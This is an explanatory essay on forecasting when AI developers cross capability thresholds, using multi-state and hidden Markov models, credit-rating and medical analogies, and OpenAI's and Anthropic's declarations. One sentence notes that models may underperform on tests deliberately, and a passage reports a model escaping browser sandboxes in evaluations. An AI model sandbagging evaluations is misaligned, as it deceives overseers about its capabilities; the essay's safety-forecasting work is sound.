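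### When the rate is unknown

Even for a single step, the formula gives the wrong answer if the forecaster doesn't know the step's rate. Suppose the rate from High to Critical is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.0 a year. The chance of a crossing within a year is 9.5 percent in the slow case and 63.2 percent in the fast one, which average 36.4 percent. The formula converts this to 89.6 percent over five years. The correct figure is 69.3 percent, the average of the five-year chances in the two cases, 39.3 and 99.3 percent.

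As with the fast and slow developers earlier, a longer wait makes the slow case more likely. Its probability rises from 50 percent to 71 percent after one year without a crossing and to 99 percent after five. The chance of a crossing in the second year, if none has happened in the first, is therefore 25 percent, whereas the formula would keep it at 36.4 percent every year.

Converting down goes wrong too. The five-year figure of 69.3 percent becomes 21.1 percent for one year, well below the true 36.4.

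When the rate is constant but the forecaster doesn't know it, the formula always gives a chance that is too high for longer horizons and too low for shorter ones. The size of the error depends on how uncertain the forecaster is about the rate. One of the invented forecasters in the section on estimating rates had a prior equivalent to seeing two crossings in four years. After seeing OpenAI's record, that forecaster gave a 37.3 percent chance of a crossing within a year. The five-year chance should then be 84 percent, but the formula gives 90 percent. The error is larger for the range of 0.1 to 1.0 because the slow case is so slow.

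Two-step forecasts have the opposite error, so no standard adjustment works for both. Most forecasts of capability levels will have several steps *and* unknown rates. In the next table, the invented developer starts below High, and the forecaster is unsure how fast AI is progressing. The speed of progress changes both rates by the same factor.

| Rates from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 | True one-year chance of Critical | Three-year chance from the formula | True three-year chance |
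|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.5 a year, known | 13.1% | 34.5% | 55.6% |
| Equally likely to be half or double those | 19.8% | 48.4% | 56.2% |
| Equally likely to be a quarter or four times those | 35.9% | 73.7% | 53.8% |

The true three-year chance barely changes from row to row, but the converted figure goes from 21 points too low to 20 points too high. The two errors cancel out somewhere between the second and third rows. To find that point, a forecaster would have to know both rates and the uncertainty about them, which is enough to calculate the three-year chance correctly without the formula.

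Transition rates that rise over calendar time bias the conversion in the same direction as extra steps do. A forecaster who expects AI progress to accelerate therefore has another reason to distrust a long-range forecast converted from a short-range one.

### When a yearly table has no half-year version

Sometimes a forecaster has a whole table of probabilities to convert. Suppose a panel of experts produces this invented one:

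| Starting from | At level 0 after a year | At level 1 | At level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 (below High) | 45% | 55% | 0% |
| Level 1 (High) | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Level 2 (Critical) | 0% | 0% | 100% |

It looks reasonable. The experts think that no developer will go from below High to Critical in a single year, and each row adds up to 100 percent. To get a half-year table, the forecaster needs a matrix that gives this one when multiplied by itself, in other words its square root:

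| Starting from | At level 0 after six months | At level 1 | At level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 67.1% | 38.1% | −5.1% |
| Level 1 | 0% | 77.5% | 22.5% |
| Level 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The rows still add up, but a probability of −5.1 percent is meaningless. It comes from the zero in the yearly table. According to the half-year figures, 38.1 percent of developers reach High in the first six months, and 22.5 percent of those reach Critical in the next six. That would put 8.6 percent at Critical by the end of the year, but the yearly table has zero, so the arithmetic balances only if a negative number cancels the 8.6 percent.

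The yearly table is therefore impossible, at least if developers can cross a threshold at any time and do so at constant rates. If 45 percent of developers below High stay there for a year and 60 percent of those at High stay at High, then 13.4 percent of those that start below High must reach Critical within the year. Constant rates can't produce a smaller share, and a larger one would require some developers to jump straight to Critical. The experts may have confused a zero rate of jumping straight to Critical with a zero probability of reaching it within a year.

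The *embedding problem* is to determine whether a given transition matrix could come from a process with constant rates. *A solution to the reversible embedding problem for finite Markov chains* (2016) traces the problem to a 1937 paper by Elfving and reports that mathematicians had solved it for two and three states but not in general. A two-state matrix can come from such a process whenever its two probabilities of staying in the same state add up to more than 100 percent. A single threshold that developers can't cross back over always meets this condition, because a developer that has crossed it stays there with certainty. The usual formula therefore never produces a negative probability for a single step.

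*Discrete-time Markov chains with random observation times* (2025) describes three ways the conversion can fail with more states: the transition matrix may have no root, its root may contain impossible entries, or it may have several valid roots. Jayasuriya and colleagues prove that there is at most one valid root if the model can't return to an earlier state and the chances of staying in each state are all different and above zero. Capability levels fit that description reasonably well, so the main danger is a root with impossible entries.

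A valid half-year table doesn't guarantee a valid table for shorter periods. If the top row of the yearly table were 45, 45 and 10 percent, the half-year root would be valid, but the three-month root would contain an entry of −0.2 percent. *Embedding of sub-stochastic matrices* (2026) extends the theory to tables whose rows add up to less than 100 percent, partly by adding a state to hold the remainder. A forecaster whose table leaves out developers that have halted could add a state for them in the same way.

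Banks faced this problem with credit ratings. Rating agencies publish yearly tables of how often companies move from one rating to another, but traders who price insurance against default need probabilities for shorter periods. Israel, Rosenthal and Wei (1999), in *Finding Generators for Markov Chains via Empirical Transition Matrices*, examined a table based on Standard and Poor's data for 1981 to 1991. In a year, 9.63 percent of companies with the top rating, AAA, fell to AA, and 0.29 percent of AA companies fell to B. The table's entry for a fall from AAA to B is zero, but if companies can fall from AAA to AA and from AA to B, there must be some chance of a company doing both in the same year. Israel and colleagues show that no set of constant rates can produce a zero like this, and that almost all of the yearly rating tables have one.

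The true probability is probably tiny but appears as zero because of rounding or a shortage of data. This problem is much worse for forecasts of capability levels. Only one completed stay at High has been recorded, so nearly every cell of an observed transition table would be zero or 100 percent.

Israel and colleagues calculate the rates that would reproduce the table exactly. Some of these are slightly negative, so they set those to zero. They then adjust the rate of leaving each state so that it still equals the sum of the rates of moving to the other states. The repaired rates produce a table whose 64 cells differ from the original's by a total of 0.0027. An older method by Jarrow, Lando and Turnbull, which assumes that no company changes rating more than once a year, is off by 0.117.

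The same repair works much less well for the invented capability table, where the negative rate is −0.26 a year, too large to ignore. Setting it to zero changes the top row from 45, 55 and 0 percent to 34.8, 48.8 and 16.4 percent. The older method does slightly better by the same measure, with 45.0, 41.6 and 13.4 percent, because it preserves the chance of staying below High. The best repair evidently depends on the table.

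In health economics, the standard example is an HIV model with three disease stages and a death state, which Jayasuriya and colleagues also used. Ermini Leaf (2022) works through it in *Maximum likelihood estimation for nonembeddable Markov chains*. The twelfth root of the yearly matrix, which should give monthly probabilities, has a −0.5 percent chance of dying for second-stage patients, and none of the seven other real roots is valid either. The cause resembles the one in the capability table. Each year, 40.7 percent of second-stage patients move to the third stage, where a quarter of patients die within a year. If the rates were constant, about 6 percent of patients who start the year in the second stage would move to the third and die within the year, but in the yearly matrix only 1.2 percent die by any route.

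Jayasuriya and colleagues replace such a root with a nearby matrix that has valid probabilities, and found that this biased the results less than the usual formula did. Ermini Leaf instead searches for the valid monthly matrix that makes the yearly data most probable, which gives the troublesome cell a monthly probability of zero. Unlike the nearby-matrix method, this search also supports proper margins of error, but it needed more than four million starting points for a model with just four states. Ermini Leaf warns that the search gets harder with more states or shorter periods, and suggests that researchers consider a different model.

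For capability levels, a different model is easier to use. A three-level ladder has only two rates, so a forecaster can ask experts for those rates and calculate the table from them. A table calculated this way can't contain an impossible zero.

### When people ignore the horizon

All of this assumes that the original probability is specific to the period in the question, and often it isn't. *Superforecasting*, a 2015 book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, describes an experiment by Barbara Mellers on forecasts about Syria. In early 2012, it was unclear whether Bashar al-Assad's regime would survive. Mellers asked one group of forecasters how likely the regime was to fall within three months, and another how likely it was to fall within six.

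| Group | Falls within three months | Falls within six months | Six-month chance if the three-month rate stayed constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular forecasters | 40% | 41% | 64% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% |

The regular forecasters gave nearly the same answer to both questions. Together, their answers imply that the regime had a 40 percent chance of falling in the first three months but, if it survived those, less than a 2 percent chance of falling in the next three. Someone could hold that view if, for instance, a decisive battle were a few weeks away. It is much more likely that the forecasters weighed the arguments for and against the regime's survival and paid little attention to the deadline.

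The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had predicted this result, based on studies in which people would pay about the same to save 2,000 birds as 200,000, a pattern called *scope insensitivity*. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) makes the same comparison but describes the periods as six and twelve months. The 64 percent figure would be the same either way, because the second period is twice as long as the first.

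The Assad question is also an extreme example. On other questions in the research, regular forecasters did adjust for the time frame, but not enough. The superforecasters' answers look quite sensible, since they are a little below the constant-rate figure, as they should be if the forecasters were unsure how fragile the regime was.

No formula can correct a forecast that barely changes with the time horizon. Converting the regular forecasters' three-month figure to a full year gives 87 percent, while converting their six-month figure gives 65 percent, so the yearly forecast would depend on which deadline the question writer happened to choose. If experts on AI answer in the same way, asking about Critical "within a year" and "within two years" could produce rates that differ by a factor of nearly two, even without any disagreement about AI.

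### Rescaling rates, and asking about two horizons

Rates avoid most of these problems because they can be multiplied and divided. A rate of 0.5 a year is 0.25 per six months, but the equivalent yearly probability of 39.3 percent can't be halved to 19.7 percent in the same way. In the running example, thirty weeks is 0.575 of a year, so the yearly rates of 0.8 and 0.5 become 0.46 and 0.29 per thirty weeks. With these rates, the two-step formula gives the correct 5.2 percent. Larger models need the matrix exponential, and Jones and colleagues show how to split the resulting formulas into pieces small enough for a spreadsheet.

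A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Ask experts about each step separately, at two or more horizons, one of them close to the time the safeguards take to build.
2. Convert each answer into a cumulative hazard, −ln(1 − p), and divide it by the length of its horizon to get a yearly rate.
3. If the rates from different horizons disagree, go back to the expert and find out why.
4. Rescale the rates to the new horizon and calculate the transition matrix.
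5. If the rates are uncertain, repeat the calculation for many plausible sets of rates, and average the probabilities only at the end.

Suppose an expert gives a developer at High a 25 percent chance of reaching Critical within thirty weeks and a 50 percent chance within two years. The first answer implies a rate of 0.50 a year and the second a rate of 0.35. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first answer alone would have put the two-year chance at 63 percent.

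The disagreement might reflect a real belief, or the expert might have neglected the deadline. The forecaster can't tell which from the numbers alone, so it helps to restate the answers in a form the expert can check. Together, the answers imply that a developer still at High after thirty weeks has a 33 percent chance of reaching Critical in the remaining seventeen months, whereas a constant rate would give 51 percent. If the expert replies that a long stay at High would suggest Critical is very hard to reach, they are treating the rate as unknown, and the forecaster can use a mixture of fast and slow rates. If the 33 percent surprises the expert, they will probably want to change an answer.

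People who are asked about both horizons may adjust their second answer to look consistent with the first. That is mostly welcome in a forecast, but it would have spoiled Mellers's experiment, which measured how people respond to a deadline when they see only one.

There is some evidence from credit risk that using several horizons helps. Long, Keenan and colleagues (2011), in *The computation of optimised credit transition matrices*, compared matrices fitted to several horizons with one-period matrices raised to higher powers. The fitted matrices matched companies' actual defaults over several periods substantially better and depended less on the Markov assumption. Long and colleagues had far more data than any AI forecaster has, so the gain may be smaller for AI forecasts.

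Experts can also be better at some horizons than others. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) examined geopolitical forecasters' estimates of risks over 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders, and accuracy fell faster with time on topics where expertise hadn't helped at shorter range. A forecaster who already has a panel's short-range results could use them to decide how much weight to give its longer-range answers.

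Often, though, the forecaster has one published number and nobody to question. FutureSearch's 31 percent forecast for Google DeepMind, which covers fourteen and a half months, is an example. Converting it to other horizons requires a guess about what lies behind it:

| What lies behind the 31 percent | Within 6 months | Within 14.5 months | Within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a known, constant rate | 14% | 31% | 60% |
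| Two steps at equal rates | 8% | 31% | 77% |
| One step at an unknown rate, equally likely to be slow or ten times faster | 16% | 31% | 52% |

A two-step model may fit better if the forecast refers to a critical level, because Google would normally pass its alert threshold first. The six-month chance would then be 8 percent, a little over half of what the usual formula gives. A forecaster who does not know which threshold FutureSearch meant should give ranges of 8 to 16 percent for six months and 52 to 77 percent for three years.

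## Skipped levels

In the running invented example, a developer has to pass through level 1 (High) to get from level 0 (below High) to level 2 (Critical). A real record might show no model at High in between. Four different things can leave such a gap:

- The developer had a model at High for a short time, but nobody evaluated it then, so the evaluators *missed* the level.
- A new model met both thresholds at once, which is a *jump*.
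- The company *removed* the middle level from its framework.
- A model met the higher threshold without meeting the lower one, and so *bypassed* the level.

A missed level calls for more frequent tests, and a removed level calls for a new data series. Only jumps and bypasses require a different multi-state model.

### Levels missed between evaluations

With invented rates of 0.8 a year from below High to High and 0.5 a year from High to Critical, the developer has a 13.1 percent chance of making both moves within a year and a 1.1 percent chance within a quarter. Cutting the period to a quarter cuts the chance to less than a tenth because, over short periods, the chance of two moves is roughly proportional to the square of the time.

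A forecaster who checks once a year should therefore expect to miss High quite often. The table gives the chance that a developer is already at Critical the first time a check finds it above level 0. The last column also includes an invented chance of jumping, explained in the next part.

| How often the forecaster checks | Appears to skip High, if jumps are impossible | Appears to skip High, if jumps are possible |
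|---|---|---|
| Every year | 24% | 33% |
| Every quarter | 6% | 17% |
| Every month | 2% | 13% |
| Continuously | 0% | 11% |

With yearly checks, about one developer in four appears to skip High without doing anything unusual. With quarterly checks, only one in sixteen does, so an apparent skip is at least a reason to look for another explanation.

Infrequent checks could easily miss a level. Someone who checked OpenAI's cybersecurity level only on the first of December would have found it below High in 2025 and at Critical in 2026. In between, the company spent 208 days at High and released several models at that level.

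Quarterly checks also become less adequate as progress speeds up. If both rates double, a quarter equals half a year at the old rates, and the chance that both moves happen between two checks rises from 1.1 to 4.0 percent.

### New models that jump two levels

In the multi-state model, a developer can cross a threshold at any moment, but real developers mostly cross one when they finish a better AI model. If a developer's best AI model is below High and its next one is past the Critical threshold, the developer never has a finished model at High.

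For example, the invented developer in the section on estimating rates has a score that drifts up by 8 points a year on average, with a volatility of 4. Suppose that its best model is 1 point below High and that Critical is another 6 points up. The next model then has to gain more than 7 points to jump straight to Critical. The chance of this is 0.6 percent if the next model comes after three months, 14 percent after six months, and 60 percent after a year. Jumps are more likely when levels are narrow and when more time passes between models.

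A single release can bring large gains. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2 percent of reverse-engineering problems within four attempts, compared with 68.7 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of breaking out of restricted software environments, Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets and Sol against one. Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 problems in attacking real software and hardware, up from 34. The same release brought hardly any gain on several of the biology tests, so a developer could advance sharply in one domain without advancing in another.

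The size of the gain also varies from model to model. In June, METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5 as roughly on trend. METR (2026) later found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable answers. Among the limitations that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists for its analysis of misaligned AI is that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

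Developers save and test unfinished versions of a model during training, and some of those versions might be at High, which makes the distinction between a jump and a missed level less clear. But if a model is at High for only two weeks of a training run, the distinction matters little in practice.

To allow jumps, the forecaster replaces the zero in the top right corner of the rate matrix. With an invented direct rate of 0.1 a year, the matrix becomes:

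| From | To level 0 | To level 1 | To level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 (below High) | −0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Level 1 (High) | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Level 2 (Critical) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The developer now leaves level 0 at a total rate of 0.9 a year, and one departure in nine is a jump. Its chance of being at level 0 after time t is exp(−0.9t), and its chance of being at level 1 is

0.8 / (0.9 − 0.5) × [exp(−0.5t) − exp(−0.9t)].

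Whatever remains is the chance of being at Critical.

| Horizon | Chance of Critical, if jumps are impossible | Chance of Critical, with a direct rate of 0.1 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| 30 weeks | 5.2% | 9.6% |
| 1 year | 13.1% | 19.4% |

The new rate triples the quarterly forecast but raises the yearly one by less than half. This is because the chance of a jump grows in proportion to time, whereas the chance of two separate steps grows much more slowly at first. Only a little of the increase comes from leaving level 0 sooner. If the forecaster lowers the 0.8 to 0.7 to keep the total rate of leaving level 0 the same, the quarterly figure is still 3.2 percent and the yearly one 18.4 percent.

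A model that forbids jumps will also handle one wrongly when it happens. If the forecaster knows the exact dates, the model gives a jump zero probability, whatever the other two rates are. If the data come from periodic tests, the model can fit a jump only as a very short stay at High, which distorts the estimated rate for every other developer. Suppose one developer reached Critical after two years at High, which gives a rate of 0.5 a year. A second developer then jumps to Critical without ever being at High, but the forecaster records it as having spent six weeks there. The estimated rate is now two crossings in 2.1 years, or 0.95 a year. This raises the estimated chance that a developer newly at High will reach Critical within a year from 39 percent to 61 percent.

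Allowing jumps creates a different difficulty, because there is almost no data for estimating their rate. Counting from the April 2025 revision of its framework, OpenAI spent about three months below High in biology, ten in cybersecurity and nineteen in self-improvement, and made no jumps in those 32 months. If the jump rate were 0.1 a year in every domain, the chance of seeing no jumps would be 77 percent. Even at 1.1 a year, which would make jumping more common than stopping at High, the chance would be about 5 percent. *SafetyDrift* could estimate jumps between risk levels because it had 2,375 transitions, whereas OpenAI has left the bottom level only three times.

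The direct rate will therefore be a guess, and even setting it to zero, which forbids jumps, is a rather confident guess. A forecaster can run the model with a rate of zero and again with about 0.1, and see whether raising the thirty-week figure from 5.2 to 9.6 percent changes a decision.

### Levels that a company removes

In February 2026, Anthropic merged its two automated-research levels, entry-level automation and dramatic acceleration, into one. Anyone still using the old levels would find a November declaration that resembles the upper level, dramatic acceleration, but no declaration for the lower one.

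That gap is not evidence of how AI models developed. Once Anthropic had removed the lower level, it had no reason to announce a crossing, so its declarations can't establish when a model first met the old condition, or whether any has. OpenAI similarly dropped the Low and Medium levels that its 2023 framework had below High. A forecaster who joined the 2023 and current editions into one series could see a domain move from Low to High without ever being rated Medium.

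### One ladder or two routes?

Anthropic's current automated-research threshold is met if models could replace the research staff at competitive cost, or if the pace of progress has doubled and automation is plausibly the cause. Because either condition is enough, a company might bypass a level. The two conditions could be successive levels, with the doubled pace coming first, or separate routes to the same threshold, which a company might complete in either order.

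The state diagrams for the two readings are:

```
One ladder

neither  -->  pace doubled  -->  staff replaceable

Two routes

             /-->  pace doubled only       --\
neither  ---<                                 >-->  both
             \-->  staff replaceable only  --/
```

A reasonable argument for the ladder is that AI that makes researchers much faster would probably come before AI that can replace all of them. Events in autumn 2026 also followed that order. Anthropic declared the threshold met because of the pace of progress, while METR, though uncertain, thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. METR made that judgement in September, based on limited access and before its longer assessment of the company.

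But a company could also replace its staff without doubling its pace. The cost condition allows the AI models to cost up to five times as much as the people, so replacing everyone might bring no more research for the money. Progress also depends on computing power for experiments. Anthropic warns in a footnote about productivity that "doubling inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress". Under the July revision, a company whose pace stayed the same would not meet the second condition, however much work its AI models did.

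Timing could also reverse the order. Anthropic compares the current pace with the fastest it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. A model that could replace the staff might exist for months before anyone could measure a doubled pace, although the policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling it only expects.

The two-route diagram fits the wording better, since Anthropic joined the conditions with "or" and attached the same safeguards to both. It also includes the ladder as a special case, in which nobody takes the lower route. If a company became able to replace its staff before it met the other condition, that would look like a skipped level on the ladder but would be an ordinary transition in the two-route diagram.

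Whether the model allows skipped levels makes no difference to predicting when Anthropic has to strengthen its safeguards. The company meets the threshold as soon as it leaves "neither", so only the total rate of leaving matters. With invented rates of 0.6 a year for doubling the pace and 0.2 a year for becoming able to replace the staff, the total is 0.8, and the chance of meeting the threshold within a year is 55.1 percent. A ladder whose first step has a rate of 0.8 gives the same figure.

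The choice between a ladder and two independent routes greatly affects the predicted chance of full replacement. On a ladder with the running example's rates, the chance of full replacement within a year is 13.1 percent at the start and 39.3 percent once the pace has doubled. With two independent routes, it is 18.1 percent both before and after, because a doubled pace doesn't affect the other route. Real routes are unlikely to be independent, since better AI models contribute to both and faster progress brings the next model sooner. To reflect this, a forecaster could use the two-route diagram with a higher rate from "pace doubled only" to "both" than from "neither" to "staff replaceable only". The forecaster would again have to use judgement to decide how much higher.

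OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity also has two alternative conditions: finding and exploiting unknown flaws, or devising whole attack strategies against hardened targets. OpenAI's description of Astra matches the first. In OpenAI's tests, Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a browser version that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 more to adapt it to the official release. The second condition requires a different ability, and a later model might be the first to meet it. OpenAI would not make a new declaration then, because it is already at Critical.

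### Skips in the public record

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly reported a true skip, whether a jump or a bypass.

| Developer | Domain | Published sequence | Skipped level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry | Below High, then High | None |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity | Below High, then High, then Critical | None |
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement | Below High, then High | None |
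| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons | Below the lower threshold, then past it | None |
| Anthropic | Automated research | Threshold not met, then met | Only the level removed in February 2026 |

Cybersecurity at OpenAI is the only sequence that reaches the top level, Critical. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High and later designated Astra as Critical. In biology, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High, following the precedent of ChatGPT agent, and no later model has gone higher. In self-improvement, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra were below High, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached High but not Critical.

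Anthropic has two ordered thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 puts the model above the lower threshold but below the upper one, with some uncertainty.

The closest case to a skipped level is in automated research. In that September system card, Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be well below its researchers and engineers. Ten weeks later, it declared the threshold met on the basis of pace. Under the 2025 levels, this might have counted as reaching dramatic acceleration without first automating an entry-level researcher. But the September comparison was with Anthropic's technical staff in general, many of whom are far more experienced than an entry-level researcher, and the November declaration was based partly on models that did not exist yet.

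A developer whose first published assessment puts it at High or Critical may have passed through the lower levels before it began publishing. Similarly, when doctors first diagnose a patient's HIV at stage 3, they do not conclude that the patient skipped stages 1 and 2. The forecaster should start the developer's record at the first published level and leave the earlier transitions unknown. This does not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, which both had earlier models below the levels in question, but it could well apply to companies that adopted frameworks later. The null result does not cover Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or any other developer.

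Precautionary ratings could also hide a skipped level. OpenAI first applied its High rating in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. If every model rated High before Astra had really been below the threshold, Astra would have skipped that level, even though the published ratings would show no skip. This is unlikely in cybersecurity, because OpenAI has retired the tests it used for High there, saying that models now do too well on them. It is a more serious possibility in biology, where OpenAI still describes its High rating as precautionary.

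The null result is weak evidence even for the two companies it covers. If one in nine departures from the bottom level were a jump, the chance of seeing no jumps in three departures would still be 70 percent.

### The warning time that a skip removes

The High level is useful partly because it gives a developer notice that Critical may be next. In cybersecurity, OpenAI had 208 days' notice. If Astra had been the company's first model above the bottom level, OpenAI might have had only the 25 days between its August warning and the declaration.

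OpenAI's warning before the High level in biology was about as short. Fortune (2025) reported on 19 June 2025 that the company expected upcoming models to reach it soon, and OpenAI began treating a model as High four weeks later.

A skip also leaves the developer with more safeguards to build. OpenAI based Astra's safeguards on those for GPT-5.6 Sol, including trained refusals, monitoring systems and later detection of misuse. For Critical, it added the tighter security and monitoring described earlier, and alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use. A developer whose model jumped from below High would need both sets at once.

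In the invented example, suppose that the safeguards for Critical take thirty weeks to build and the developer starts when testing shows it has reached High. With continuous testing and no jumps, it finishes in time in 75 percent of cases. Quarterly testing lowers that to 70 percent and yearly testing to 57 percent, because the developer sometimes misses High. If jumps also occur, at the direct rate of 0.1 a year, the figures fall to 63 percent for quarterly testing and 51 percent for yearly testing.

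More frequent testing can recover the time lost to missed levels but not the time lost to jumps. The alternative is to start building safeguards before reaching High. A developer below High that starts today has a 9.6 percent chance of reaching Critical before it finishes, even when the model allows jumps. But it may build the safeguards years before it needs them, or design them for abilities that turn out differently.

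Tests for the higher level also have to be ready early. METR could not put an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities with the tasks it had, and said it would need harder ones. If a developer's only tests are for High, a very good result shows that the model has reached High but not whether it has gone further.

Removing a level takes away warning time in much the same way. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1's effect on the speed of its research as in line with current trends. On 10 November, it declared the automated-research threshold met. The lower threshold it had removed in February might have prompted some of the preparation earlier. Anthropic now writes in its policy that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

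## When nobody is sure whether a level has been crossed

Most calculations so far have treated a developer's capability level as known. In practice, the developer estimates its level from tests that can be wrong, and everyone else relies on what the developer announces. A developer can declare a threshold met months before or after crossing it, or when it has not crossed it at all.

### A test that can be wrong

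A *hidden Markov model* handles this uncertainty by adding a second layer to the multi-state model. In the first layer, the true level changes at certain transition rates, as before. The second layer is a table of how likely each test result is at each true level. The forecaster sees only the test results and uses them with both layers to calculate how likely each true level is.

Jackson, Sharples and colleagues (2003) set out the method for medicine in *Multistate Markov Models for Disease Progression with Classification Error*. One of their examples was screening for abdominal aortic aneurysms, which are bulges in the body's main artery. The stage depends on the artery's width, which is measured by ultrasound, so a small error can put a patient in the wrong stage. A patient measured just above a cutoff one year and just below it the next would seem to have recovered. The hidden Markov model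 allows for a mistake in one of the scans, and it estimates the error rates and the transition rates together.

In the running invented example, a developer that starts at level 0 (below High) has a 13.1 percent chance of being at level 2 (Critical) after one year. Suppose it then runs a test for Critical that detects 80 percent of true crossings and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of other cases. Both error rates are invented too. For 1,000 such developers, the results would be:

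| True level | Positive test | Negative test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At Critical | 105 | 26 | 131 |
| Not at Critical | 87 | 782 | 869 |
| Total | 192 | 808 | 1,000 |

Of the 192 developers with a positive result, 105 are really at Critical, or 55 percent. The same calculation as a formula is

(0.131 × 0.8) / (0.131 × 0.8 + 0.869 × 0.1) = 0.55.

So even after a positive result on a fairly good test, the chance that a developer is at Critical is close to even, because the many developers below Critical produce so many false alarms. A negative result is more decisive here and lowers that chance to about 3 percent.

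The probability after a test depends heavily on the starting probability. If the developer had already been at High a year ago, the starting probability would be 39.3 percent, and the same positive result would raise it to 84 percent. Two forecasters who disagree about the transition rates can therefore see the same test result and reach different conclusions about whether the crossing has happened.

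A second positive test would raise the 55 percent to 91 percent, but only if the two tests' errors were independent. If the first positive was a false alarm caused by questions the model had seen in training, a second test with similar questions would probably give another false alarm.

Later results also change the estimate of where the developer stood earlier. Suppose the developer's first yearly test is negative and its second is positive. After the first test, the chance that the developer is already at Critical is 3 percent. The second result raises the chance that it was at Critical during the first test to about 9 percent, because a missed crossing would explain both results. If the positive result came first, a forecaster who took both results literally would record a fall from Critical, which the multi-state model does not allow. The hidden Markov model instead gives a 30 percent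 chance that the developer is at Critical.

Frequent testing reduces the number of missed levels but creates more chances for false alarms. If errors are independent, a developer that stays at High all year and tests every quarter has a 34 percent chance of at least one false alarm. For a forecaster who counts the first positive result as a crossing, these false alarms have the same effect as an extra transition rate of 0.42 a year, almost as large as the true rate of 0.5.

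### Where the error rates would come from

Medical researchers can often estimate a test's errors by comparing it with a better test, or by counting apparent recoveries from a disease that never improves. AI developers can estimate a test's false-alarm rate by running it on old models that are clearly below the threshold. But they can't measure how many true crossings the test detects until they have a model that has crossed, so they have to guess the detection rate when they interpret the first positive result in any domain. In cybersecurity, OpenAI has had models that crossed the threshold only since the late summer of 2026.

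Some evidence is too weak to change the probability much. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low, based partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. Other evidence, including METR's own evaluations, still led METR to agree that the risk was very low.

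Models may also underperform on tests, deliberately or not, which lowers the detection rate.

### How OpenAI decided about Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in GPT-6 Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. A company could reasonably say it "cannot rule out" a capability whether it put the probability at 10 percent or 60 percent. OpenAI tightened its security immediately but did not yet declare the threshold met.

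By 1 September it had much more evidence. Asking how often a model still at High would produce each result helps to weigh it.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is weaker evidence than it looks. A Critical model would probably do very well on the test, but a strong High model might too, since the test uses known vulnerabilities and the threshold concerns unknown ones. Astra may also have seen the answers, which would weaken the evidence further. On OpenAI's replacement test, which used newer flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, Astra took control of the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while generating far less text. OpenAI says Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during that test.

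The expert-led assessments came closest to testing the threshold itself. Astra built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox (the restricted area that contains web pages) and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control. A model below the threshold would presumably succeed at such attacks much less often.

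To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose OpenAI initially thought there was a 25 percent chance that Astra was at Critical. If a perfect ExploitBench score is twice as likely from a Critical model as from a High one, the score raises that chance to 40 percent. If the browser and operating system attacks are twenty times as likely from a Critical model, they raise it further, to 93 percent. This calculation treats the results as independent, which they aren't entirely, but the attacks would still have mattered far more than the score.

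The published results don't fully meet the definition. The first condition for Critical requires working attacks on "many" hardened systems without human intervention, while OpenAI's announcement describes attacks on browser software and one operating system. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research, telling reporters that Astra can work across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". That is a slightly looser standard than no human intervention. OpenAI may well have unpublished results, since details of new attacks are dangerous. The September declaration is still the best supported of those on the public record, though it too involved judgement about how much evidence was enough.

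### Declaring a level as a precaution

OpenAI could have declared Astra Critical on 7 August as a precaution. It had earlier declared models High in biology and cybersecurity while unsure whether they had reached that level, and Anthropic had similarly applied its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025. With Astra, OpenAI responded to the uncertainty by issuing a public warning and strengthening safeguards, and it applied the Critical label 25 days later.

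A precaution makes sense when a missed crossing would be much worse than a false alarm. Suppose a developer thinks that going without necessary safeguards is nine times as bad as building unnecessary ones. It should then act once the chance of a crossing exceeds 10 percent, the point where acting and waiting have equal expected harm. In the invented example, the chance is 55 percent after one positive test, so this developer would act immediately. A developer that insisted on 90 percent confidence would wait for a second positive test whose errors are independent of the first's.

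Two developers with identical AI models and test results could declare a crossing a year apart if they test once a year and require different levels of certainty. A forecaster therefore needs to know how sure each company must be before it makes a declaration, which companies mostly don't quantify. A precautionary declaration by itself may show only that the chance of a crossing was too high to ignore.

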